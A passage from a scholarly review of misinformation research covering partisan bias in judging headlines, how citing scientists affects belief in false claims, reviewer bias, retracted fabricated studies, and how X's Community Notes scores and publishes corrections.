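*Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation* (Gawronski, Ng and Luke, 2023) reports four experiments designed around this distinction, with 2,423 participants in total. In the first, 185 Democrats and Republicans judged sixty headlines. Half the headlines favoured each party, and half of each group were true. The researchers left out the names of the news outlets. In many earlier studies, the false headlines appeared with the name of a dubious outlet, so participants could reject them without considering the claim.

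Participants told true headlines from false ones about equally well whichever party a headline favoured, but their threshold for accepting a headline was much lower when it suited their own side. Another 188 people said whether they would share each headline online. They were as willing to share false headlines as true ones, and they favoured their own side about as strongly as the first group did.

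In the second experiment, some participants had seven seconds to give their first reaction, while others had unlimited time and instructions to think carefully. Thinking carefully made people slightly better at telling true headlines from false ones when they judged truth, but it did not reduce the partisan difference in thresholds. Nudging people to slow down might therefore help them judge headlines a little better without making them more even-handed.

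*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in a larger dataset of 256,337 judgements by 11,561 people, pooled from 31 American experiments. Participants were right about 68% of the time. They were readier to call a headline true when it fit their politics, with an estimated effect of 0.29 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.37). The estimated effect of this fit on their ability to tell true headlines from false ones was 0.10 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.20). If that small effect is real, people are slightly better at judging headlines that suit them, which is the opposite of what we would expect if agreeable falsehoods were harder to spot.

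Sultan and colleagues also measured analytic thinking with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. People who solved more of the puzzles were better at telling true headlines from false ones and were generally readier to say "false", but their threshold for saying so depended more than other people's on whether a headline fit their politics. This resembles Kahan and colleagues' claim that numerical skill worsens political bias, which later studies did not reproduce. Sultan and colleagues advise caution because the effect is modest. According to *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, an earlier signal detection analysis by Batailler and colleagues found no such effect.

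Familiarity may explain part of the effect of political fit. In the six studies that asked whether participants had seen a headline before, people were much more likely to call a headline true if it was familiar. People tend to see agreeable news more often, so Sultan and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity could explain some or even all of the apparent political bias. If it explains all of the bias, fitting a newly invented study to readers' politics would do little to make it more believable until they had seen it a few times.

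Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. They measured how well people told true news from false by the difference between the average ratings of each, in standard deviations. The overall difference was large, at 1.12. They found no evidence that it depended on whether the news fit participants' politics. The estimated change was 0.08 (interval −0.01 to 0.17), and even 0.17 would be small beside 1.12. But participants were much more sceptical of news that clashed with their politics, by 0.78 standard deviations.

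The result on political fit comes from only some of the participants, in 31 samples from 14 of the papers. Still, it agrees with the American data.

These findings support a weaker claim than "agreeable falsehoods are harder to spot" suggests. People more often believe falsehoods that fit their views, and a forger gains from that whatever the reason. But there is little sign that agreement stops readers from telling true headlines from false ones. They hold agreeable headlines to a lower standard, whether true or false.

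Judging agreeable headlines more strictly can also lead people to reject true ones. Suppose the resident reads a hundred agreeable headlines, ninety of them true, and judges them as strictly as disagreeable ones. The resident will believe two fewer false headlines but reject eighteen more true ones. The stricter standard is worth adopting only if believing a false headline is at least nine times as bad as rejecting a true one. Pfänder and Altay note evidence that some measures against misinformation, including media literacy tips and educational games, may also make people doubt true news.

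### Are rejected truths the bigger problem?

Gawronski and some other psychologists think that rejecting unwelcome truths is a larger problem than accepting welcome falsehoods. Pfänder and Altay similarly conclude that people are too sceptical about news they disagree with, rather than too gullible about news they agree with.

Their evidence is a score that subtracts people's error on false news from their error on true news. A score of zero means people doubt truths as much as they believe falsehoods, and a positive score means they doubt truths more. The score for disagreeable news was 0.58, well above zero. For agreeable news it was −0.20, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.01, so it was not reliably different from zero. On this measure, people are too harsh on disagreeable news and fairly balanced on agreeable news, though they may be somewhat credulous about the latter, since almost all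 of the interval is below zero.

In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) showed 80 political headlines to 274 American Democrats and Republicans, who rejected 54% of the true headlines and accepted 28% of the false ones. In a second study, 222 people judged statements about COVID-19 vaccines, rejecting 34% of the true statements and accepting 24% of the false ones. Participants in both studies were therefore more likely to reject a true item than to accept a false one. However, these figures combine agreeable and disagreeable items, so they do not show how many of the rejected truths were unwelcome.

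The argument is stronger outside the laboratory, where most news is true. Suppose the resident reads a hundred agreeable and a hundred disagreeable headlines, and ninety in each group are true. The resident will believe four agreeable falsehoods and reject thirty-six disagreeable truths. The two thresholds are equally far from neutral, so the ninefold difference arises entirely because true headlines outnumber false ones nine to one. Reducing the resident's hostility to opposing news would therefore do more to make their beliefs accurate than reducing their readiness to believe agreeable news.

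However, the number of mistakes does not measure the harm they do. A resident who rejects a true report about jobs at the smelter keeps their existing opinion, but one who accepts the forged asthma study becomes surer of something on false grounds and may repeat it at a public hearing. Accepting four falsehoods could do more damage than rejecting thirty-six truths if one of the falsehoods was a forgery meant to influence a decision.

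The psychological part of the argument has a weakness, because a score of zero may not reflect how people treat news they have no opinion about. Pfänder and Altay recommend that future studies include neutral items for comparison. Abendroth and Richter (2026) included such a comparison in *More than true or false*. They wrote true and false claims about disputed scientific issues, such as the false claim that German biomass could already meet the country's entire demand for fuel. They asked each German participant for a position on every issue instead of inferring it from a political party, and people who preferred neither side of an issue provided the neutral judgements.

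| Participants | Welcome falsehoods accepted | Neutral falsehoods accepted | Unwelcome truths rejected | Neutral truths rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 students | 56% | 47% | 42% | 34% |
| 50 adults | 60% | 46% | 41% | 22% |
| 226 adults | 47% | 40% | 38% | 31% |

In all three experiments, participants accepted welcome falsehoods more often than they rejected unwelcome truths, the reverse of the supposed imbalance. They believed welcome falsehoods 7 to 14 points more often than neutral ones, and rejected unwelcome truths 7 to 19 points more often than neutral ones. The two effects were nearly equal except in the smallest sample.

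The choice of items probably explains much of the conflict. Abendroth and Richter wrote their claims to resemble news posts, and their participants tended to say "true" even when they had no opinion on the issue. Participants in Hubeny and colleagues' political study accepted fewer than half of the true headlines, so those headlines must have seemed fairly implausible. Researchers can make either doubt or credulity look like the main problem by choosing different items, so neither imbalance should count as a general fact about readers.

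The finding about discrimination is less sensitive to this choice. The overall percentages that Abendroth and Richter report convert to d′ values of roughly 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 for agreeable claims, and 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8 for disagreeable ones. These figures are rough because they combine everyone's answers, but they give no sign that agreement made people worse at telling true from false.

The percentages also don't show who is most at risk from congruent falsehoods. In the political study, Hubeny and colleagues used each person's answers to half of the headlines to predict which congruent falsehoods they would believe in the other half. The best predictor was a low threshold for believing headlines of every kind. Poor discrimination between true and false headlines and a partisan difference in thresholds each improved the prediction. Many of the people who believe congruent falsehoods may therefore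 believe most of what they read, including material from the other side.

### What the experiments leave out

In almost all these experiments, researchers told participants to judge whether something was true, which people rarely set out to do when they read the news. Pfänder and Altay suggest that this instruction may improve discrimination between true and false. The sharing experiment supports this, since people thinking about what to share showed no discrimination.

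Abendroth and Richter tested whether people notice falsehoods when nobody asks them to judge truth. Participants read claims one word at a time and then said whether the last word appeared in blue. People tend to be slower to answer "yes" to an unrelated question just after reading something they recognise as false, so a delay suggests they noticed the falsehood. The 226 adults answered "yes" more slowly after false claims than after true ones when the claims contradicted their beliefs, but there was no reliable difference when the claims agreed with their beliefs. An earlier experiment with 84 people had produced the same pattern.

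This is the best evidence here that agreement can affect whether people notice falsehoods, as well as how readily they accept them. Ignorance doesn't easily explain the result, because the 226 adults had correctly answered an average of 30 out of 40 questions about the relevant facts. But the effect was very small and only just statistically significant, and when the same people were asked directly whether the claims were true, they were no worse at telling true from false on the agreeable ones.

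The experiments also provide little evidence about falsehoods wrongly attributed to a trusted source. Sultan and colleagues found that people were better at telling true headlines from false ones when the source was shown, while Pfänder and Altay found no reliable difference. Neither result shows what happens when the source is misleading. If readers do use the outlet's name to recognise false news, that habit would make them more likely to believe a forged study under a real university's name.

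The most serious limitation is the source of the false headlines. Researchers usually take them from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, so somebody has already doubted each one and shown it to be false. The sample therefore excludes falsehoods that nobody doubted, which could be the hardest to spot and are the thesis's main concern.

Three papers in the review by Pfänder and Altay partly avoided this problem. Their researchers collected headlines as news outlets published them, and participants judged them soon afterwards, at about the same time as fact-checkers or the researchers did. The 10,170 American participants were worse than average at telling true news from false, and leaned towards believing too much. Other studies may therefore have found readers sceptical and good at spotting false news partly because they used falsehoods that fact-checkers had already caught.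 However, these results concern news in general and do not show that agreeable falsehoods were especially hard to recognise.

The selection of headlines could affect the comparison between agreeable and disagreeable news if subtle falsehoods deceive one side more than the other. In most of these experiments, the same false headline is congruent for one party and contrarian for the other, so an unusually crude falsehood should be easier for both to reject, but a subtle one may not be equally hard for both. Suppose that supporters of regulation accept 80% of true headlines in its favour and opponents accept 60%. If supporters also accept 40% of crude falsehoods and opponents 20%, d′ is 1.1 for both groups. If supporters accept 70% of subtle falsehoods and opponents only 30%, because opponents search for flaws that supporters never look for, d′ falls to 0.3 for supporters but only to 0.8 for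 opponents. An experiment that used only the crude falsehoods would miss this difference. These figures are invented, and Abendroth and Richter found no such pattern with claims they wrote themselves, which no fact-checker had selected.

A falsehood that fits what nearly everyone believes is even harder to study, because researchers need to compare people who hold the belief with people who oppose it. Of the 73 students Abendroth and Richter tested, 67 took one position on climate change and only three took the other. Few people may think to send such a falsehood to a fact-checker, either.

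## Does trusting science protect people or expose them?

Most of the best-known experiments varied whether a claim suited the reader's politics, so they reveal little about falsehoods attributed to a trusted source. Science is a good subject for studying these falsehoods because many people trust it, and because a forger can easily imitate a study or quote an invented professor.

### The same falsehood from scientists and from activists

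In *Misplaced trust*, O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin (2021) tested whether people who trust science believe a false claim more readily when it cites scientists. They ran four online experiments in the United States and registered their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. Each participant read one of two versions of a false article.

Two of the experiments, with 532 and 472 participants, used a story about the fictional "Valza virus", which a government laboratory had supposedly created as a weapon and then covered up. In one version, scientists at prominent universities said that studies in their laboratory proved this. In the other, activists made the accusation. Because the virus was invented, participants could not have had an opinion about it beforehand. They may still have had opinions about laboratory-made viruses, because the researchers collected the data between April and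 July 2020, when conspiracy theories about the origin of COVID-19 were common.

A third experiment, with 605 participants, used material from real websites claiming that genetically modified (GM) food causes tumours and that the agrochemical company Monsanto was hiding the danger. The scientific version cited a 2012 feeding study that its journal had since retracted. The activist version made the same arguments without scientific credentials.

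Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the article was "credible", "probably true" and so on. They also voted on whether to share it, then rated eight statements about their trust in science. The table gives the predicted results for readers whose trust was one standard deviation above or below average (about 4.0 and 2.5 out of 5 in the first experiment).

| Experiment | Trust in science | Belief, activists cited | Belief, scientists cited | Would share, activists cited | Would share, scientists cited |
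|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus, 532 people | High | 2.90 | 3.77 | 59% | 76% |
| Virus, 532 people | Low | 3.90 | 3.82 | 92% | 90% |
| Virus, 472 people | High | 2.83 | 3.48 | 46% | 58% |
| Virus, 472 people | Low | 3.32 | 3.55 | 53% | 59% |
| GM food, 605 people | High | 2.98 | 3.59 | 49% | 78% |
| GM food, 605 people | Low | 3.77 | 3.96 | 90% | 89% |

In all three experiments, high-trust readers believed the article more when it cited scientists. Pooling the results, O'Brien and colleagues estimated this effect at 0.50 standard deviations (95% interval 0.26 to 0.75). For low-trust readers it was 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.15), so they believed the article about equally whether or not it cited scientists. The estimated interaction, which measures how much the effect of citing scientists depends on trust, was small and fairly uncertain, at 0.27 (0.05 to 0.49). In the experiment with 472 people chosen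 to resemble the national population, the interaction for belief was statistically significant in the simpler of two models but not in the fuller one. The interaction for sharing was not significant.

High-trust readers never believed the article more than low-trust readers did, although the title *Misplaced trust* suggests that trusting science leaves people worse off. When activists made the virus claim, high-trust readers believed it less than low-trust readers did, by 1.0 point in one experiment and 0.5 in the other. When scientists made it, the gap nearly disappeared in both. With GM food, the gap shrank from 0.8 to 0.4. Readers who trusted science more were more resistant to the falsehood, but citing scientists removed much or all of that extra resistance. Warren (2021) summarised the same experiments for the British Psychological Society under the headline *People who trust science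 are less likely to fall for misinformation*, which fits the data about as well as the original title does.

The difference between the two versions matters more to a forger than the difference between readers. A university's name on the invented nickel study might not sway residents who distrust science, since they would judge it on other grounds. Among residents who trust science, it could turn mild doubt into mild belief, as it did with the virus story. These readers tended to doubt that story when it came from activists and believe it when it came from a source they trusted, which is some evidence that the source route can work without help from the belief route. However, O'Brien and colleagues did not ask what participants already thought about secret government laboratories.

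### Knowing how research works

O'Brien and colleagues also tested methodological literacy, meaning knowledge of how to judge scientific evidence. One question asked what would best support the claim that a vibrating dumbbell builds "incredible strength". The right answer was a trial in which people who used the vibrating dumbbell could lift heavier weights after eight weeks than people who used ordinary ones. One wrong answer was a survey in which users of the vibrating dumbbell reported better muscle tone. Participants in the first experiment averaged 3.7 out of 8 on the test.

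People who scored one standard deviation higher in literacy believed the virus story about 0.2 points less on average. There was no reliable sign that this difference depended on who made the claim.

The GM food experiment was less encouraging. More literate readers believed the claim less when it came from activists, but when it came from scientists, literacy made almost no difference among readers with average trust in science. Further analysis traced this to one of the two articles, which gave details of the retracted feeding study. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that people who understand research methods look for published, peer-reviewed experiments, and this article described one without mentioning the retraction. They had not predicted the result and did not find it with the virus story, so the experiment needs repeating. If the result holds up, knowledge of methods may give little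 protection against a competent forgery, because a forger can invent a control group as well as the results.

In their fourth experiment, O'Brien and colleagues tried to change how people read the GM food article by first asking them to list three things. One group listed examples of people needing to think for themselves and not blindly trust what the media or other sources tell them. Another listed examples of science benefiting humanity, and a control group listed interesting landscapes. Of the 613 participants, 382 passed a simple attention check.

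Among the 382, average belief was 3.23 after the reminder to think critically, 3.40 after the reminder about science's benefits and 3.54 after the landscapes. Compared with the landscapes, the critical reminder lowered belief, while the science reminder had no reliable effect. Belief was reliably lower after the critical reminder than after the science reminder only when the analysis included people who had failed the attention check, so the experiment gives weak support for choosing one over the other.

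The reminder to think critically worked about equally well whether the article cited scientists or activists. That could mean people examined the evidence better, or that they became more suspicious of everything. The experiments can't show which, because they included no accurate articles. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite other research in which people who trust science are more likely to accept accurate scientific information.

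### How far to trust these results

The experiments did not randomly assign anyone to trust science. People with high and low trust probably differ in other ways too, such as religion, since one of the eight trust statements compared science with the Bible. Participants also reported their trust after reading the article, which could have changed it. The fourth experiment came closest to testing whether trust itself makes people believe false claims, and its reminder of science's benefits did not increase belief.

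Oddly, about nine in ten low-trust readers in two of the experiments would have shared the article whichever version they read. They may be credulous, or they may distrust governments and companies so much that they believe a cover-up story without an expert behind it. Some may also have answered carelessly. Five of the eight trust statements expressed distrust, so a participant who ticked "strongly agree" throughout would score 2.5 for trust, almost exactly the value used for low trust in the table, and 5 for belief, whoever the article cited. Even a modest number of such people would make low-trust readers look more credulous than they are. O'Brien and colleagues removed people who failed an attention check from both virus experiments, but a survey error prevented this in the GM food experiment.

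The articles were also crude. O'Brien and colleagues wrote the virus story in the informal style of a conspiracy website, and both versions alleged a cover-up. Few people trying to pass for scientists would write that way. In *Alternative science against the corrupt elites?*, Kuru and Zhang (2026) call the fictional virus one of the "less realistic examples" in this research. They showed 900 adults in Singapore false messages about COVID-19 vaccines or GM food, or a message on an unrelated topic. Some of the false messages imitated science with a formal tone, structured reasoning, invented statistics and a mistaken claim about causes. Some accused the authorities of censorship.

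The scientific style made the false messages more credible, by 0.38 standard deviations when they contained no accusation of censorship. False messages in this style were about as credible as the unrelated message, while plainer ones were clearly less credible. Most of the difference in credibility came from the vaccine messages, but the scientific style did not make people see vaccines as riskier or make them less willing to be vaccinated. People who read the scientific version of the GM food message without the accusation saw more risk in GM food than people who read the unrelated message, and were less willing to eat it.

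Accusations of censorship made the messages less believable, so the cover-up story in the American experiments may have put some readers off. A forger who left it out might persuade more people. The nickel study needs no such story because it only has to report a plausible asthma rate.

Kuru and Zhang measured the belief that self-serving elites control science and suppress dissent, but they did not test the related question of whether people who trust science were more easily misled. The effects of the belief varied between the two topics. They also found that people confident with numbers saw more vaccine risk after reading the scientific version without the accusation. They treat both results as provisional.

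### Which science do people trust?

Asking people whether they trust science doesn't show whom they count as scientists. In *Why do some people who trust in science also believe in scientific conspiracy theories?* (2026), Michele d'Errico and Taha Yasseri argue that where people get their idea of science matters more than their general trust in it. They describe an Italian chemist and a radar researcher who announced in March 2025 that satellite radar had revealed a city up to two kilometres beneath an Egyptian pyramid. This kind of radar cannot detect anything more than a few metres underground, and archaeologists quickly dismissed the claim. The radar researcher still presented it at length on Joe Rogan's podcast in January 2026, where listeners who admired science heard technical vocabulary from a man with relevant credentials.

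The article is based on a survey of 843 US residents that d'Errico and Yasseri (2026) report in *What They Don't Tell You About Conspiracy Theories*. They measured "genius mentality", the belief that science advances when exceptional individuals overturn the consensus by intuition. They also asked whether people preferred to learn about science from podcasts and documentaries or from expert-vetted sources. People who scored higher on genius mentality, or who preferred the informal sources, believed more conspiracy theories. Both traits were more strongly linked to conspiracy belief than education or politics were.

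In d'Errico and Yasseri's preprint of *What They Don't Tell You About Conspiracy Theories*, trust in science and trust in scientists both strongly predicted lower belief in conspiracy theories. Genius mentality, the attitude that worries d'Errico and Yasseri, went with markedly more conspiracy belief among people with little or moderate trust in scientists, but made almost no difference among those who trusted scientists most. These findings are partly at odds with their fear that trust in science is "compatible with believing almost anything" that sounds scientific.

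This is consistent with the finding that citing scientists can win over people who trust science. Many conspiracy theories accuse mainstream scientists of lying, which gives people who trust scientists a reason to reject those theories. The forged nickel study doesn't accuse any scientists, so it doesn't give them that reason. The survey measured everything at once, so it cannot show whether podcasts lead people to conspiracy theories or people who already believe the theories seek out such podcasts.

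Distrust of science can be equally selective. In *Quasi-universal acceptance of basic science in the US*, Pfänder, Kerzreho and Mercier (2025) gave Americans the established answers to basic science questions, such as whether an electron is smaller than an atom, and asked whether they accepted them. Participants accepted 95.1% of the answers overall, and those who said they had no trust in science still accepted 87.3%. Pfänder and colleagues conclude that people reject particular scientific claims rather than science as a whole.

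*Mapping the interaction between science and misinformation in COVID-19 tweets* (2025), an analysis of about 407 million tweets, found that many users shared both scientific publications and unreliable content. Some may have shared a paper to attack it, but posting real research doesn't guarantee that a user can recognise unreliable content.

### Experts and results they like

A scientist reviewing a paper for a journal knows more about the subject than an ordinary reader and has taken on the job of looking for mistakes. Peer review would be a dependable safeguard if agreeing with a paper made only untrained readers less careful.

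Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested this with 75 reviewers for a journal that promoted behaviourist psychology. Behaviourists were then defending the use of rewards in classrooms against critics who argued that children lose interest in an activity once the rewards stop. Mahoney sent the reviewers an invented study of this question, and 67 replied. Every version had the same introduction and description of the method, but the results differed. One group saw results that favoured rewards. A second saw the same curves with the labels swapped, so that the results counted against rewards. A third saw no results, and two more saw ambiguous results.

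On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers gave the method an average of 4.2 when the results favoured rewards and 2.4 when they did not. Those who saw no results gave it 3.4. The difference between 4.2 and 2.4 was statistically significant, but the study was too small to show whether reviewers were generous to welcome results, harsh on unwelcome ones, or both. Reviewers typically recommended accepting the welcome version after moderate revision, and rejecting the unwelcome one or revising it heavily.

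Mahoney had overlooked a mistake in the manuscript. It described dividing eight children equally into three groups, which is impossible, and its table of results showed twelve children. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who saw welcome results (25%) pointed out the mistake, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw unwelcome results (71%).

Like the students in the death-penalty experiment, the reviewers could defend their lower ratings by saying that a surprising result made them suspect a hidden flaw. But every reviewer could see the impossible division, and most of those who liked the results missed it or let it pass. This is direct evidence that experts find fewer errors in research they agree with, though the sample was small and Mahoney inferred the reviewers' views from their association with the journal instead of asking them.

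Jonathan Koehler's 1993 study covered a topic on which scientists disagree more sharply. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about parapsychology research, Koehler sent an invented study of extrasensory perception to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics. Versions of the invented study differed in whether they found evidence of telepathy and whether their methods were good or poor. The response rate was 38% among parapsychologists and 30% among sceptics. Both groups rated studies more favourably when the results agreed with their beliefs. This tendency was somewhat stronger among sceptics, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

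The sceptics could offer the same defence, since they had strong scientific grounds for thinking telepathy impossible. But the parapsychologists no doubt thought they had good grounds too, and the ratings don't show which group's confidence was justified.

Reviewers may also favour a result because it is positive, whether or not it supports a theory they hold. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes an experiment in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read versions of a clinical trial report that were identical except for whether the trial had found a difference between treatments. Reviewers of the version with no difference detected more errors, scored the methods lower and were less likely to recommend publication. They may simply find positive results more interesting or useful, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that prior beliefs influenced them.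 Discover Magazine's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* reports a later study which found that reviewers do prefer statistically significant results, but that the effect is not huge.

### Two studies that fell apart when people examined the data

Peer reviewers usually judge the written paper without auditing the raw data, so they can miss a fabrication whatever they think of the result. In December 2014, the journal *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour, a graduate student who had supplied the data, and the political scientist Donald Green. It reported that one doorstep conversation with a gay canvasser made Californian voters more supportive of same-sex marriage, and that the change lasted for months.

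David Broockman and Joshua Kalla wanted to build on the result with another experiment. Far fewer people answered their survey than LaCour had reported for his. Broockman and Kalla contacted the company that had supposedly run LaCour's survey, and its staff knew nothing about the project. Working with Peter Aronow, the two also found that the voters' starting opinions closely matched the answers in an existing national survey, and that the later answers were more regular than real people's answers usually are. They published their analysis in May 2015. Green asked for a retraction, and *Science* retracted the paper that month.

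Many people welcomed the study, but it also surprised political scientists, who had usually seen the effects of persuasion fade quickly. No one has measured how much either reaction affected its acceptance. The broader idea had some truth in it. In 2016 Broockman and Kalla reported a real experiment in which doorstep conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Someone who had believed in such conversations because of LaCour's data would have been partly right about canvassing, despite being wrong to trust the data.

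The other case unfolded faster. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published an analysis linking hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted against COVID-19, to a higher risk of death. A small company called Surgisphere supplied what it described as the records of about 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals. Within days the World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug. Outside researchers and journalists then noticed that the paper reported more COVID-19 deaths in Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded over the same period. More than a hundred scientists signed an open letter questioning the data. Surgisphere refused to give auditors the full records, and three of the paper's four authors, all except Surgisphere's founder, retracted it less than two weeks after publication.

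Officials had reason enough to act on the paper because it concerned an urgent medical decision and appeared in a leading journal, though critics of Trump may also have welcomed the result. The paper's importance also led experts to examine its numbers. Two researchers uncovered LaCour's fabrication when they tried to use his study's methods. They took its attractive finding seriously and hoped to build on it, which gave them a reason to check it that a reader who merely agrees with a headline doesn't have.

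## Who else would catch an agreeable falsehood?

People who oppose a claim have a reason to check it, because they would like it to be false. They can catch a falsehood that the intended audience accepts without checking, but only if they see it.

A few outsiders can make exposure much more likely, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose the harm version of the nickel study goes to 400 members of an environmental group, each with a one in a thousand chance of calling the university and exposing the forgery. The chance that at least one does so is 33%. If 30 opponents of regulation also see the study, each with a one in fifty chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure rises to 63%. A forger who keeps the study from those 30 people nearly halves the risk and loses almost nobody the study could have persuaded. The forger of a contrarian falsehood can't do this, because the critics are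 the intended audience.

### Partisans as fact-checkers

In January 2021 Twitter, now called X, began piloting Birdwatch, which let volunteers flag a tweet as misleading and write a note explaining why. Allen, Martel and Rand (2022), in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other*, used its records to study who challenged whom, inferring people's politics from the accounts they followed. Volunteers were more likely to criticise tweets from the other political side and to rate that side's notes as unhelpful. The politics of the people involved predicted these judgements far better than the content of the tweets or notes did. Yet professional fact-checkers examined 57 flagged tweets and agreed that 86% were misleading.

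Martel, Allen and colleagues measured the preference more closely in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, using records of 4,025 volunteers from the pilot's first five months. Two professional fact-checkers judged 461 of the flagged tweets. Paid online workers judged which party each tweet favoured. The flags on these tweets divided as follows.

| Whom the tweet favoured | Flags on misleading tweets | Flags on accurate tweets |
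|---|---|---|
| The other side | 67.1% | 16.2% |
| The volunteer's own side | 11.8% | 4.8% |

Volunteers aimed five flags in six at the other side. These flags were no less accurate than the rest. About 81% of them were on misleading tweets, compared with 71% of the flags aimed at their own side. But only 15% of all flags on misleading tweets came from people whose side the tweet favoured. Nobody counted the tweets that volunteers saw and didn't flag, so we can't tell what share of their own side's falsehoods they missed.

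The same paper reports a survey in which the gap almost closed. The researchers showed 2,380 Americans a single page of 80 headlines, 60 political and 20 about entertainment. Half the political headlines were false, and half favoured each party. Participants could flag any headline they thought was false, but had to write an explanation each time. The odds of flagging a false headline were only about 21% lower when it suited the participant's own side.

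The most likely reason for the difference is that survey participants all saw every headline and were asked to help find the false ones, while volunteers on Twitter saw what was in their feeds and chose what to challenge. People can apparently recognise many of their own side's falsehoods when asked to check them, which agrees with the finding that readers tell true from false about equally well on both sides. But they seldom look for these falsehoods on their own. The two settings also differed in other ways, and Snopes had already identified the survey's false headlines.

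Removing partisans from such a system would make it worse. Almost a third of the survey's participants flagged nothing. The more politically motivated half wrote 10,259 flags, while the other half wrote 5,305. The motivated participants knew more about politics, held stronger positions or disliked the other party more. They put 77% of their flags on false headlines, compared with 62% for the other half, and flagged more falsehoods on their own side. On Twitter, the more politically extreme volunteers flagged about twice as many misleading tweets as the others, with the same accuracy. According to a later version of the paper, *Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking*, such users also rate other people's notes well.

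Partisanship therefore motivates much of the checking that volunteers do, and most of that checking targets the other side's claims. This works well when both sides see a falsehood, but one that only one side sees is left to the few people on that side who check their own side's claims. Partisan checking may also do little about falsehoods on subjects with no organised opponents. About four-fifths of the notes in the field data concerned politics.

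### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Birdwatch first published a note when a large enough share of its raters found it helpful, so one political side could get a note published if enough of its members rated it helpful. On 28 February 2022 the platform switched to bridging, a rule based on agreement across viewpoints (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). The programme is now called Community Notes, and Meta has adopted a version of it.

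Once a volunteer has written a note, other volunteers rate it as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Software then fits a formula to all the ratings in the system:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings and i_u is how generous rater *u* tends to be. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's viewpoint is f_n, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for generosity and viewpoint. The software has no information about anyone's party, so it estimates viewpoints from the ratings alone, giving similar values to people who rate the same notes alike.

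X's main model publishes a note if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note meets some further conditions that *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes. The fitting procedure penalises large values of both numbers, but i_n five times as heavily as f_n. So when praise for a note could reflect either its helpfulness or its viewpoint, the software attributes most of it to viewpoint.

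For example, suppose someone posts the harm version of the nickel study on X, and a volunteer adds a note that the university ran no such study. Assume a typical note gets 0.5, supporters of regulation have a viewpoint of 0.5 and opponents −0.5, and very many people rate the note. The formula then gives these results.

| Who rates the note | i_n | f_n | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides, all "helpful" | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |
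| Opponents "helpful", supporters "not helpful" | 0 | −1.00 | No |
| Only opponents, all "helpful" | 0.22 | −0.56 | No |
| Only supporters, all "helpful" | 0.22 | 0.56 | No |

The last row matters most for congruent falsehoods. Even if the supporters catch the forgery themselves and unanimously endorse the note, X won't publish it, because nobody from the other side has rated it. The example is simplified, since real raters don't fall into two neat groups and X now runs several scoring models. But it is consistent with Laprevotte's data, in which only 2.2% of published notes had fewer than three ratings from one of the two sides.

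A small audience also makes it harder for a note to qualify, because the penalty on i_n has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. A note's average rating must exceed what the raters' generosity and viewpoints predict by 0.47 if it has 50 real ratings, and by 0.76 if it has 10, a margin few notes could reach.

The rule also means a correction needs approval from some of the people who like the falsehood. This gives a determined audience a near-veto, and Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5 to 20% of raters can suppress a helpful note. But in practice, people often approve corrections to their own side. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* counts posts as misleading only when users with diverse viewpoints agree that they are, and still finds 131% more misleading posts from Republicans than from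 Democrats. Bridging evidently doesn't prevent volunteers from correcting partisan falsehoods, at least those that reach both sides.

Divisions other than politics may also matter. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings with two viewpoint numbers per person instead of one. The first corresponded to left and right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second measure and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Andreou and Sirivianos acknowledge that some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But if their interpretation is right, a correction that cites a health agency may go unpublished even when left and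 right agree about it.

### How often a note appears, and how late

Volunteers wrote 857,256 Community Notes on X between November 2025 and August 2026, and X published 91,670 of them, or 11%. Meta publishes 6%. In *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) examined notes written since January 2024 and found that the published share had been falling since May 2024. Raters had rejected only about 3.5% of the notes, while 87.1% were still marked as needing more ratings.

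Laprevotte looked at 529,847 unpublished notes that met every condition of the main model except the 0.40 threshold. About a third would have reached the threshold with more ratings like those they already had. But among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

Notes also tend to appear late. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median of 18.1 hours between a post and the appearance of its note, whereas an average post gets half its reposts within 6.25 hours. Notes reduce sharing once they appear, by 45 to 62% in the studies Laprevotte cites, but by then most people who will see the post have usually seen it.

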